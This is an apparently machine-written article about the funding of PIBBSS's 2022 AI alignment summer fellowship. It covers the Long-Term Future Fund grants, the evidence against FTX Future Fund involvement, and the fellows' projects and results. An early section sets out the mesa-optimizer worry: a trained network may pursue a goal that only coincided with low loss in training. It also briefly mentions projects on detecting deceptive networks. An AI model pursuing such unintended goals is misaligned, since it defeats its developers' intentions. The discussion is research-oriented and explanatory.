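# The FTX Future Fund and the funding of PIBBSS's first summer research fellowship, 2022

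## PIBBSS and the plan for a first fellowship, 2021 to early 2022

The PIBBSS Fellowship is a research programme in which people from other sciences and from philosophy spend about three months on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The first fellowship took place in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows. The organisation behind it used to have the same name but now calls itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). The fellowship has kept the old name and still runs, and in 2026 it was recruiting for a first winter cohort in Cape Town.

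The only known grant for the 2022 fellowship is $305,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is older than the FTX Future Fund and separate from it, despite the similar name. The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaker that opened in February 2022 with money mainly from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and closed when his exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. No primary source found so far shows Future Fund money going to PIBBSS.

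### Learning from intelligence that already exists

In 2021, the AI systems that most worried alignment researchers did not exist yet, so nobody could study them directly. Researchers could experiment on existing machine-learning models and hope that the findings would carry over, or they could reason mathematically about idealised agents. The founders of PIBBSS wanted to also use evidence from the intelligent behaviour of organisms, brains, markets and institutions, which other sciences have long studied. In a review written after the summer fellowship, the organisers called this approach "the PIBBSS bet".

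Evolution offers a good example of such a transfer. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Over many generations it produced humans, who can plan. But humans mostly do not plan for the spread of their genes. They want food, company, sex and status, which for most of human history went along with having children who survived. Contraception later let people pursue these wants without having children.

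Now put the training of a neural network in the place of selection. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, step after step, to lower a measure of error called the loss. Low loss plays the part of reproductive success and the network plays the part of the organism. The worry that follows is that a network might do well in training because it has acquired some goal that merely went along with low loss there, and might then pursue that goal in situations where the two no longer coincide. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues set out this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), where they called a trained system that does its own searching for ways to reach a goal a "mesa-optimizer". (Hubinger later evaluated PIBBSS's application for the LTFF.)

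The biology is one case, and taken alone it shows only that an optimising process can produce an optimiser with different aims. It does not show how often that happens or whether neural-network training is the kind of process that does it. Training differs from evolution in obvious ways. Mutations are blind, while a training algorithm calculates which direction of change will lower the loss. Selection acts on a genome, which gives only a rough plan for a brain that then learns for itself, while training acts on the network's parameters directly. Developers also choose the training data and can start again if they dislike the result. Only someone who knows evolutionary biology well can say which of these differences matter, and most alignment researchers had no time to learn it that well.

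One project that the organisers suggested before the fellowship concerned robustness, the ability of living things to keep working despite mutations and environmental disturbances. Biologists have two explanations for it. Robust designs may be so common among possible designs that a random search will probably find one. Or selection may favour robustness, because mutations and disturbances weed out fragile designs. If something like the first explanation held for neural networks, ordinary training might produce robust models without much help, whereas under the second, developers would have to build selection for robustness into the training. An evolutionary biologist would know how the field argues for each explanation and where the arguments are weak.

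Other proposals rested on looser parallels. Tropical rainforests have a lot of energy flowing through them and many species with simple, specialised ways of feeding. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and some forage with a more general kind of intelligence. One project would have explored whether this pattern could help predict if AI will arrive as one general agent or as an ecosystem of specialised services. Its first task would have been to check whether the pattern holds at all across deserts, mountains and seas.

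The rainforest case illustrates the standard objection that two systems can look alike on the surface but differ in the mechanism that matters, which makes the analogy useless or even misleading. The organisers accepted this, and PIBBSS replied that researchers should draw on other disciplines while "remaining vigilant about the disanalogies" between natural systems and possible AI designs. They also built two checks into the programme. Alignment researchers proposed the projects, so that each began with a question somebody in the field wanted answered. Each fellow also worked with a mentor, the organisers expecting that the fellow would notice oversimplified biology and the mentor would notice oversimplified claims about AI.

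That is a sensible arrangement, though vigilance alone does not tell anyone which parallels hold. The pairing also works only if both people understand enough of the other's subject to see where the analogy is weak. The organisers ran into this problem, reporting after the summer that transfers of ideas from evolutionary theory to deep learning had stalled because they lacked a richer account of which concepts in the two fields correspond.

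### The organisers and their call for applicants

In her Foresight Institute profile, Nora Ammann describes herself as the co-founder and head of PIBBSS, with a background in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy. She was a research affiliate of the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. She developed and organised the fellowship with a colleague known as TJ, and Anna Gajdova and Cara Selvarajah were also on the organising team. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study supported the fellowship as partners.

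PIBBSS's call for applicants, *Announcing the PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, offered fellows 10 to 12 weeks on a project at the intersection of their own field and AI safety, under an experienced alignment researcher. It invited applicants from fields including evolutionary biology, ecology, neuroscience, linguistics, sociology, political economy, legal theory, statistical mechanics and media studies. The organisers wanted people with graduate-level research experience or the equivalent. They offered $3,000 a month, travel costs and two retreats in Europe, and fellows could work from wherever they lived.

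Such people were hard to reach, since a good ecologist or legal theorist had little reason to read the forums where alignment researchers post announcements. The organisers held an online question-and-answer session on 12 January 2022. They also extended the deadline from 16 to 23 January, and a version of the call with the new date, titled *What can we learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI systems?*, went out on a computational-biology mailing list.

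Gajdova (2022), in *PIBBSS Fellowship: Bounty for Referrals & Deadline Extension*, then offered $500 for referring an applicant who was accepted and $100 for one who reached an interview. A referral counted if the referrer was the first to mention the fellowship to the applicant or was the main reason they applied. Gajdova expected to interview 20 to 40 people, accept 5 to 15 and finish selecting in mid-March. Even if every interviewee had come through a referral, the bounties would have cost about $10,000, which is cheap for reaching people outside the usual circles. One commenter asked whether a team could share a place, with each member working part-time. Gajdova said no, because the fellowship needed a nearly full-time commitment from each person.

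### Two funds with similar names

Both funds grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Both aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, but they differed in age, size and donors.

The LTFF is one of several funds within EA Funds. Donors pay into it, a small team of fund managers assesses applications, and the managers later publish a list of grants, often with their reasons. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grants report (2021), it spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. As it grew, it came to rely on larger donors. *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022) lists two large grants that the fund received at the end of 2021: about $1.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing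 Fund, which recommends grants mostly paid by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

The FTX Future Fund launched on 28 February 2022. It announced that it planned to give away at least $100 million that year, about seventy times what the LTFF had spent in 2020, and that it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, whose main donor was Bankman-Fried. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions to the foundation. Nick Beckstead ran the fund as chief executive, with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The four could hardly investigate $100 million of projects in the ordinary way, and they said they wanted to test decentralised methods that took little of their own time.

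Their first method was an open call. The fund published its areas of interest and a long list of projects it would like to see, and gave applicants three weeks, until 21 March, to fill in a form. Applicants could request any sum. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, or 4 per cent, for about $26 million. First reviewers scored each application out of ten. A fifth scored six or more, and the fund supported 18 per cent of those. The team found the exercise slow and had no plans to repeat it soon.

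The fund's staff liked regranting better. The fund gave each regrantor, an outside person working part-time, a budget for about six months. The regrantor found a person or project and recommended a grant. Staff then checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable purpose, and normally approved it unless they found a problem. Most answers came within 72 hours. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) announced a first group of 21 regrantors, with budgets that typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, and said they did not plan to publish the regrantors' names. In early April the programme grew to more than 100 regrantors, and by mid-June it had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Staff also made 25 grants on their own initiative, worth about $73 million, which was more than the open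 call and regranting put together.

The order of events is evidence against the Future Fund as the original source of PIBBSS's money. A Future Fund grant may sound plausible partly because PIBBSS fits the regranting programme rather well. The programme favoured new projects, newcomers to the field and approaches that other longtermist funders had neglected, but many other small new projects also fitted that description.

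| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August to December 2021 | The LTFF pays its grant for the fellowship |
| 16 January 2022 | First deadline for applicants |
| 23 January 2022 | Extended deadline |
| 28 February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund launches |
| Mid-March 2022 | PIBBSS expects to finish selecting fellows |
| 21 March 2022 | The Future Fund's open call closes |
| Early April 2022 | Regranting expands to more than 100 regrantors |
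| Mid-June 2022 | The fellowship begins |

The LTFF grant and the call for fellows both came before the Future Fund launched, and PIBBSS thanked the LTFF by name in the call. So the organisers already had money and had closed applications when the Future Fund began taking proposals. The dates don't rule out a later top-up from the Future Fund, since PIBBSS could have applied to the open call in March, or a regrantor could have proposed a grant in the two months before the fellows started.

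## Who paid for the 2022 fellowship

### The $305,000 grant

The Long-Term Future Fund paid $305,000 for the fellowship between August and December 2021. The fund's payout report for that round, *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), lists the recipient as "EA Switzerland/PIBBSS Fellowship" but does not explain EA Switzerland's role. PIBBSS was new at the time, so EA Switzerland was probably its fiscal sponsor, a registered organisation that receives and holds grants for a project with no legal entity of its own.

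This was a large grant by the fund's standards. The round gave about $2.1 million to 34 grantees, and roughly a seventh of that went to PIBBSS. Hubinger evaluated seven of the grants, and the largest of those after PIBBSS's was $250,000 for a software library. The approval was less unusual than the size, since the fund approved 54 per cent of the applications it did not immediately reject.

Hubinger wrote that the fund decided "primarily based on the strong selection of mentors excited about participating". The fund had little else to judge by, since there were no fellows to assess yet and PIBBSS had never run a fellowship. The mentors, who were going to propose the projects, had at least said they were interested. Their enthusiasm was decent evidence that alignment researchers wanted help from other fields, but weaker evidence that an ecologist or a philosopher could provide it within three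 months.

Hubinger's main reservation was that many of the fellows would know little about effective altruism or AI safety, and he worried that they might not stay and keep doing good safety work after the summer. A newcomer may need much of a 12-week fellowship just to learn what the open problems are, and the field loses most of that learning if they then go back to their old subject. The fund went ahead because it thought alignment badly needed such people, and because it wanted to find out how many of them would stay.

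### Whether FTX money came through the LTFF

One could still suppose that FTX money reached PIBBSS through the LTFF. The dates rule out the Future Fund as the source, because it did not exist yet, but they do not rule out a private donation from Bankman-Fried. The LTFF accepted donations from the public, and according to the Future Fund's launch announcement, he had set out at the age of 20 to earn as much as he could and give it all away.

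The two large grants that the LTFF disclosed receiving, though, came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, not from FTX. The LTFF had applied to institutional funders in the second half of 2021 so that it could make every grant it thought good enough. It is unclear whether these two grants paid for PIBBSS, because the LTFF had been making payments since August and may have used older donations. Even if Bankman-Fried did give something to the LTFF in 2021, the fund's managers would still have been the ones who decided to fund PIBBSS.

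The LTFF itself no longer exists. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, a Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.

### The search for a Future Fund grant

In its call for applicants, PIBBSS thanked the LTFF for "a grant" and mentioned no other funder. This is good evidence about its funding up to January 2022, but not about any money that arrived in the spring. In the review it wrote after the summer, PIBBSS thanked more than thirty people by name but no funders. Since the review leaves out even the LTFF, which certainly paid, the absence of FTX is not evidence about whether FTX paid.

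A copy of the Future Fund's own list of grants from 27 July 2022 has 112 entries, 46 of them regrants. The list does not include PIBBSS, EA Switzerland or any of the four organisers, and no grant description matches the fellowship. The closest Swiss entry is a $52,000 regrant to rent and furnish an effective altruism office in Zurich for a year.

The Future Fund's published list of grants includes several similar programmes. AI Safety Camp received $290,000, partly for its directors' salaries. The ML Safety Scholars Program received $490,000 to teach up to 100 students over nine weeks that summer, and a six-week AI safety residency in Berkeley received $60,000. The Future Fund clearly liked this kind of project and was willing to publish such grants.

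The Future Fund also backed recent LTFF grantees. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for a different voting system, got $50,000 in the same LTFF round as PIBBSS and then $300,000 from the Future Fund. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative got $250,000 from the LTFF and then $100,000 from the Future Fund. David Manheim got $70,000 from the LTFF for his own work and to set up ALTER, an organisation in Israel, and the Future Fund later listed grants of $320,000 and $200,000 for ALTER. A top-up for PIBBSS would therefore have been quite ordinary in 2022, but the fund listed its grants to these three and listed none for PIBBSS.

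How much should that absence count for? The trouble is that the list was far from complete. By the end of June 2022 the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The 112 entries on the July list add up to about $91 million. So at least 150 grants were missing, worth around $41 million, and most of the missing ones were regrants. The gap depends heavily on size:

| Size of regrant | Made by mid-June 2022 | On the July list |
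|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | 13 |
| $50,000 to under $500,000 | 47 | 28 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | 5 |

If a regrantor had given PIBBSS $20,000 for extra travel, the grant would almost certainly not be on the list. The smallest regrant listed was $25,000, which suggests that the fund did not publish very small ones. A regrant of $100,000 would have had perhaps a 60 per cent chance of appearing. The list includes about 70 per cent of the grants that came from the open call or that staff made on their own initiative (66 of 94). Both percentages may be a little high, because some of the listed grants could date from after mid-June.

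The absence of a PIBBSS regrant from the July list is decent evidence against a grant big enough to have paid for much of the fellowship, but almost no evidence against a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially put the chance that PIBBSS had received a regrant of between $50,000 and $500,000 at 20 per cent. If 60 per cent of such regrants were listed, not finding one for PIBBSS should lower that chance to about 9 per cent. For a regrant under $50,000, of which only about 12 per cent were listed, it would fall only from 20 to 18 per cent.

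It also cannot cover anything the fund published later in the year. The Internet Archive saved the regrants page on 24 October 2022 and the grants page on 1 November, shortly before FTX collapsed. Those copies are the obvious place to look for a later entry. Another way to find out would be to ask the regrantors, but Aschenbrenner and Beckstead kept those names private.

Future Fund money could also have gone directly to a fellow. The Future Fund made regrants to individuals for a few months of AI safety research, such as $28,500 for a summer in Berkeley and $37,500 for three months' work. A recipient could in principle have spent the summer as a PIBBSS fellow. However, none of the published descriptions of these grants mentions PIBBSS, and a personal research grant would make the Future Fund a funder of the fellowship only if it was meant to pay for the fellowship.

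### How far $305,000 would go

If the Future Fund did not contribute, could the LTFF's money have been enough? PIBBSS has not published a budget for 2022, but it did say what it offered. Twenty fellows at $3,000 a month for three months come to $180,000, which leaves $125,000 of the grant for everything else. (Counting exactly 12 weeks instead of three months would bring the stipends down to about $166,000.)

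"Everything else" included two retreats, one outside Oxford and one near Prague, for the fellows, their mentors and a few guests. Fellows could claim support for travel and accommodation, for instance to visit a mentor, and could work from a shared office in Prague. Some of the organisers, who had spent months recruiting and selecting people before the programme began, presumably needed paying. The referral bounties added at most about $14,000 for a cohort of 20.

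The cohort was also bigger than the 5 to 15 fellows that Gajdova had expected in January 2022. The LTFF had already made its grant by then, so each additional fellow left less for the rest of the programme:

| Fellows | Stipends for three months | Left from $305,000 | Left per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $45,000 | $260,000 | $52,000 |
| 15 | $135,000 | $170,000 | about $11,300 |
| 20 | $180,000 | $125,000 | $6,250 |

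Going from 15 fellows to 20 added $45,000 in stipends and nearly halved the money left per fellow. This is probably the best circumstantial evidence that there was a second funder. PIBBSS was choosing its fellows while the Future Fund's open call was running, and if the organisers had found more good candidates than they could afford, they would have had good reason to apply.

But the organisers may have been able to afford 20 fellows all along. Gajdova's range was a forecast of how many people they would accept, and she did not say that money limited it. In January they did not know how many strong candidates would apply from outside the usual circles, so a cautious estimate made sense whatever the budget was.

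The $125,000 was not obviously too little either. If each of the two retreats cost $1,000 a head, which is only a guess, and all 20 fellows and 14 mentors attended both, the retreats would have taken $68,000 and left $57,000 for travel, housing, the office and staff. That would have been tight if the organisers drew full salaries from the grant, but fairly comfortable if they were mostly volunteers or had other jobs. The fellowship's partner institutions may also have covered some costs or lent rooms, and a few fellows may have needed no stipend because they already had a salary.

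In an appeal for donations some years later, PIBBSS estimated that one more fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months. At that rate, twenty fellows would cost $600,000, which is $295,000 more than the LTFF grant, or $30,000 per fellow compared with $15,250. This gap does not show that another funder paid the difference. The later programme included research management and engineering support as well as salaries, and PIBBSS warned that its figures were approximate and could be too high. As a new organisation running its first programme, PIBBSS may also have paid its staff very little. If EA Switzerland held the money, its 2022 accounts should show whether any other grant came in for the fellowship.

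## The summer of 2022: fellows, projects and results

### Fellows and mentors

The organisers received 121 applications, gave about 60 of the applicants a work task, interviewed about 40 and chose 20 as fellows. Many philosophers, physicists and neuroscientists applied, but fewer biologists and computational social scientists did. The organisers thought they had done badly at attracting applicants from the theoretical social sciences, although their call had named legal theory and political economy among the fields they wanted.

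The cohort had about five philosophers, four people from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Fourteen alignment researchers mentored them. One mentor, Peter Eckersley, died near the end of the programme.

As Hubinger had expected, many fellows knew little about AI safety. Six had almost no previous contact with the subject, ten had heard of AI risk but had never taken part in technical discussions of it, and only four had taken part in such discussions. The organisers therefore ran a six-week reading group on AI risk before the 12-week fellowship, which ran from mid-June to early September.

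The first retreat, outside Oxford, continued the teaching with introductory lectures on information theory and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Other sessions covered why AI systems with very different goals might all seek power, and how to recognise where an analogy breaks down. At the second retreat, near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended, fellows presented their work and practised finding the causes of scientific disagreements. One such disagreement was over whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human thought than in the behaviour of single cells.

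Between the retreats, the fellowship held weekly check-ins and a talk roughly every two weeks. Speakers included the biologist Michael Levin, on agency at different levels of living systems, and Simon DeDeo, on the theory of explanation.

### Why some research areas went better than others

The fellows worked on about 18 projects. The organisers sorted these into six areas and estimated each area's share of the whole:

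| Research area | Typical topics | Fellows | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | What agency, goals and optimisation are | about 5 | 4 | 25–30% |
| Alignment of complex systems | Adaptive behaviour in systems of many kinds and sizes | about 4 | 3 | 20–25% |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | How minds work, and whether digital minds would matter morally | about 2 | 2 | 5–10% |
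| Foundations of prosaic alignment | How to interpret trained networks, teach them values or catch them deceiving | about 5 | 5 | 25–35% |
| Ethics of machine learning | How AI affects what societies know and believe | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Applied prosaic alignment | Experiments and engineering with machine-learning models | 2 | 2 | 5–10% |

Prosaic alignment is research on aligning systems built with present machine-learning methods. The organisers thought its foundations were very likely critically important, but projects there struggled most, and their mentors were less excited about them afterwards. Projects in agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds made progress more consistently. Even so, only about half of them gained momentum, which would be four or five out of nine.

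The organisers attributed the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher who studies decisions and a researcher in agent foundations both already talk about beliefs, utilities and choices, and they often ask similar questions. The fellowship only had to steer the philosopher towards the questions that matter for alignment. Evolutionary biology and deep learning share no such vocabulary, so transfers between them stalled. For example, it is unclear whether a neural network corresponds to one organism or to a whole population.

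The prosaic projects that did gain momentum tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning. This makes sense, and the organisers admitted they had not taught enough of it. But there were only five projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment, so one or two capable fellows could explain the pattern.

The areas may also have differed less than they seemed to. In agent foundations, a sharper question or a cleaner definition counts as progress, and it may take years to find out whether it was useful, while a claim about how neural networks learn can run into contrary evidence within weeks. Fellows in prosaic alignment may have done equally good work and judged it more harshly. The organisers acknowledged that conceptual research helps alignment mostly indirectly, by improving predictions of how AI will behave and by feeding into later technical work. A fellow who works close to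 their own field will probably have an easier summer, but alignment may gain more when a fellow succeeds in applying their expertise to a more distant problem.

### The organisers' figures

In their review, the organisers estimated that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They believed that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, compared with what they would otherwise have done. Some fellows had changed their research direction or career, taken jobs, or begun helping to build the field. The organisers also counted three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors.

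The figure for exposure is the easiest to believe. Sixteen fellows arrived without any technical exposure, and the programme gave them 18 weeks of it, counting the reading group. However, this is mostly a measure of what the organisers provided, with little information about what the fellows did with it.

The claim about 12 fellows is more ambitious because it depends on what they would have done without the fellowship. The organisers inferred this largely from how little many of the fellows had known about alignment. But everyone in the cohort had chosen to apply to an AI safety programme, and 14 already knew something about AI risk, so some might have found another way into the field.

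The organisers interviewed about 40 people, and the 20 or so who did not become fellows would have made a fairly good comparison group. If the fellows were much more likely than the other interviewees to be working on AI safety three years later, that would be decent evidence that the fellowship mattered. It would not be conclusive, since the organisers presumably chose the people who seemed most promising.

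The estimate of research progress has a different problem. The people who made it had selected the fellows, supported them through the summer and applied for money to run the fellowship again. Ammann and Nesic (2023), in *Announcing the 2023 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, wrote that PIBBSS was "overall pleased with the results" and had therefore decided on a second round. The organisers were fairly open about their failures and gave ranges rather than exact figures. Still, "interesting progress" is a matter of judgement, and a sceptical outsider might have counted three fellows or twelve as having made it.

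The mentors' opinions are somewhat more independent. Ten of the 14 answered a survey. Eight said the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who said it had been better. If all four mentors who did not answer were disappointed, the share who were satisfied would fall from 80 per cent to 57 per cent. The mentors had joined because they liked the idea, so they were not neutral either. But experienced alignment researchers were scarce and had plenty of other things to do, and a mentor who thought the summer had been wasted had little reason to hide it. The mentors said they had gained new perspectives on their own research, possible collaborators and some concrete results.

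The organisers said that it was largely too early to tell whether fellows would stay in the field, but that the early signs were good.

### What the fellows published

The organisers picked out three pieces of work that particularly excited them: one on how brains shape their own rewards, one on a dynamical-systems view of goal-directed behaviour, and one on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. The review did not link to any of this work, and a commenter asked why. Another reader guessed there was nothing to link to yet, because the organisers had listed a shortage of "communicable research output" as one of the programme's main failures.

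That guess was partly right. The organisers replied that they had not meant the review to cover individual projects, and that much of the work was still unpublished. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues. Others were still working on their projects and wanted to wait, or worried that publishing might spread dangerous information. Some projects had only aimed to inform the mentor's research. The organisers also blamed academic incentives, which had led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have reached other alignment researchers sooner.

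These are all normal reasons for not having published a few months after a summer project, but a project that had made no progress would have looked the same from outside. Although the organisers offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation with project evaluators, on condition of some confidentiality, this did not help other readers check the estimate of 6 to 10.

The reply did mention that one of the two teams working on the dynamical-systems theme had posted two updates on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. These were almost certainly the posts by a group of four who gave only their first names. In the earlier post, they introduced Ramana and Abram as the alignment researchers and Josiah and Daniel as doctoral students in logic and philosophy of science.

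The four had spent a few weeks before the summer developing five possible projects, and they asked readers which looked most promising. One project started from the fact that human preferences are inconsistent and change over time, so the preferences an AI system tries to learn may not exist in any settled form. Another was about working out an agent's concepts from its behaviour. Theorems in decision theory recover an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences, but they assume that the observer already knows which possibilities the agent distinguishes. The team wanted to drop that assumption.

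### From expected utility to dynamical systems

The team's second post, *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, developed another of the five ideas. It starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives it.

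This theory predicts very little unless one already knows what the agent values and believes, because one can always invent a utility function that fits the behaviour afterwards. A rock, for instance, maximises expected utility if its utility function ranks staying where it is above everything else. Yet if a skilled agent wants to solve a Rubik's cube, people expect to see a solved cube. The team wanted to know when thinking of something as a utility maximiser justifies an expectation like that.

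For this they borrowed a definition of optimisation from another alignment researcher, Alex Flint. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to reach a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A marble in a bowl is an example. The target is the bottom of the bowl, and the larger set, called the basin of attraction, is the whole inside surface. If someone pushes the marble up the side, it rolls back down. A rock on flat ground is not an optimising system, because it stays wherever someone puts it.

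Mathematically, an optimiser in this sense is a dynamical system (a set of states with rules for how they change) that has an attractor. It is more robust if more starting states lead to the attractor and disturbances matter less. The team hoped to prove that as an expected-utility maximiser gets a richer set of actions, the system it belongs to becomes a more robust optimiser. Such a theorem would connect what is rational from the agent's point of view with what happens in the world.

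To state the theorem, they needed to add probabilities and utilities to the dynamical system. They attached both to trajectories, which are complete histories of the system. If time moves in steps, a trajectory specifies one configuration for every step. The probability of an event such as "the cube is solved at step 50" is then the probability of the set of all trajectories in which that happens.

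The next ingredient was a decision theory from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which every proposition has a desirability, including propositions about what the agent does. Suppose a proposition p can come true in several ways, p₁, p₂ and so on, which exclude each other and cover all the cases. Its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …

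For a robot hand, solving the cube within a minute might be worth 10, solving it later 4 and never solving it 0. If a certain first turn gives these results chances of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the desirability of that turn is 5 + 1.6 + 0, or 6.6. The robot calculates this figure for every available turn and chooses the turn with the highest. Its decision changes the dynamical system by moving it into one set of trajectories and ruling out the others.

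The team had not settled what an action should be in this picture. The agent might choose between sets of trajectories at certain moments, as the robot does here. It might instead choose the rules by which the system changes. Or it might be part of the system, with its way of making decisions already fixed in the starting configuration. Each option would lead to a somewhat different theorem, and the team had not yet proved any of them.

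It was also hard to define a "small" target. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion configurations and only one is solved, so the target is tiny if size is measured by counting configurations. If size is measured by probability, the target is nearly as large as it could be for someone who knows that a good robot is working on the cube, since they think it will very probably end up solved. A commenter suggested using the probability that the cube would be solved with no agent present, or with one acting at random. The team agreed that this might work in some cases, but thought it could be hard to say in a principled way what the world would be like without the agent.

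The post is good evidence for the organisers' view that some subjects transfer easily. Jeffrey's theory was already about beliefs, desires and actions, so the team could apply it to an alignment question without inventing new terms. As a research result the post is modest, about what one would expect partway through a summer. It states a problem clearly and gives some of the mathematics needed to work on it.

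### Who stayed

The fellowship also led to projects that continued after the summer. Three fellows were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists, although it is unclear whether they finished it. Another fellow was organising a workshop on AI risk at the 2023 conference on artificial life, a field that studies living things by recreating their processes artificially.

That workshop took place on 28 July 2023, in Sapporo and online, according to Rory Greig's announcement. A speaker who published his talk as *AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents* credited Greig and Simon McGregor with organising it. The conference, ALIFE 2023, also listed them and Chris Buckley as organisers of a special session on "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency". PIBBSS did not name the fellow involved. McGregor seems more likely than Greig to have come in as an outsider,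 because he was at the University of Sussex while Greig worked at DeepMind. Whoever it was, a fellow was still working on AI safety almost a year after the programme ended and was bringing it to a new group of scientists.

The clearest case of a longer career is Daniel Alexander Herrmann, almost certainly the Daniel of the two posts. Principles of Intelligence quotes him on its website as a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. He credits the fellowship with helping him see how to connect academic philosophy with AI safety research, which he says is a large part of how he tries to make a difference. Hubinger had worried that fellows would go back to their old subjects. Herrmann stayed in philosophy but kept working on AI safety within it, and as a professor he can also interest students and colleagues who would never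 apply for a fellowship.

Jan Kirchner made a more complete switch, from neuroscience to a research job at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He says the programme gave him the environment he needed to move into alignment. His testimonial does not mention a year, so it is unclear whether he belonged to the 2022 cohort. The same is true of Gabriel Weil, a law professor who says the fellowship gave him his start in AI safety, and of Agustín Martínez Suñé, who went from a doctorate in computer science to a postdoctoral position at Oxford. Their careers show that outsiders from several fields stayed in the field after a PIBBSS fellowship, but not how common this was, because organisations tend to feature their happiest alumni on their websites.

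Principles of Intelligence also reports that it has placed 73 alumni in government, AI safety labs and universities. At most 20 of them can be from the 2022 fellowship. The total also does not separate people who moved into AI safety from academics who went back to the kind of university job they would have had anyway.

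## Funding and fellowships after FTX's collapse, 2022 to 2026

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about two months after the first PIBBSS fellows had finished. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who had already been paid might also have to return the money, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators recover some of the payments it made before it failed.

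FTX's collapse did more harm to organisations that had relied more heavily on the Future Fund. The known funding for the first PIBBSS fellowship came from the LTFF and exceeded the $305,000 from 2021.

### The LTFF's second grant for 2022

The next payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a further $180,200 for Nora Ammann. The LTFF approved the grant in June 2022 to support the fellowship "with more fellows than originally anticipated" and to set up a local residency. That brings the LTFF's known spending on the first fellowship to $485,200, or about $24,300 per fellow.

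This probably explains how PIBBSS could afford a larger cohort than planned without a second funder. After stipends, the organisers had about $305,000 left for everything else, instead of $125,000. They could still have received a small Future Fund regrant, but the budget no longer has a gap that requires one.

The timing is a little odd, since PIBBSS had planned to choose its fellows by March. Either the organisers accepted more people than they could yet pay for, or the LTFF had told them informally that the money was coming.

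The Future Fund existed by June 2022, so some FTX money could have reached the LTFF by then. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the LTFF's funding that year. The LTFF again made the decision, regardless of who provided the rest.

The LTFF also supported individual fellows. In May 2022 it gave Josiah Lopez-Wild $2,500 for a computer for the fellowship, and in January 2023 it gave him an $8,000 scholarship for his doctoral research. He is almost certainly the Josiah who worked on the dynamical-systems project. It gave Daniel Herrmann $64,000 in October 2022 so he could teach less and spend more of his doctorate on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. These grants helped at least two fellows keep working on alignment within philosophy.

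### Raising money after the collapse

Even organisations with no Future Fund grant had to compete for less money. At the end of 2022 the LTFF raised its standard for approving grants because less funding was available for long-term projects overall. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the LTFF had just under $1 million in reserve, roughly one month's spending, and had put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants that met its standard.

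PIBBSS got through FTX's collapse quite well. In March 2023, the LTFF approved $100,000 for six additional fellows. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for that summer's fellowship. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates this grant to the same month in *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). The two grants come to about $18,800 for each of the 18 fellows in that round, nearly a quarter less than the LTFF had spent per fellow in 2022.

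The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) became a regular supporter later that year. PIBBSS also raised money on Manifund, a website where charities post projects and regrantors have budgets to give away, much as the Future Fund's regrantors did. Two regrantors, Ryan Kidd and Gavin Leech, each gave $25,000. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* dates Leech's grant to December 2025.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
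|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | LTFF | $100,000 | Six additional fellows |
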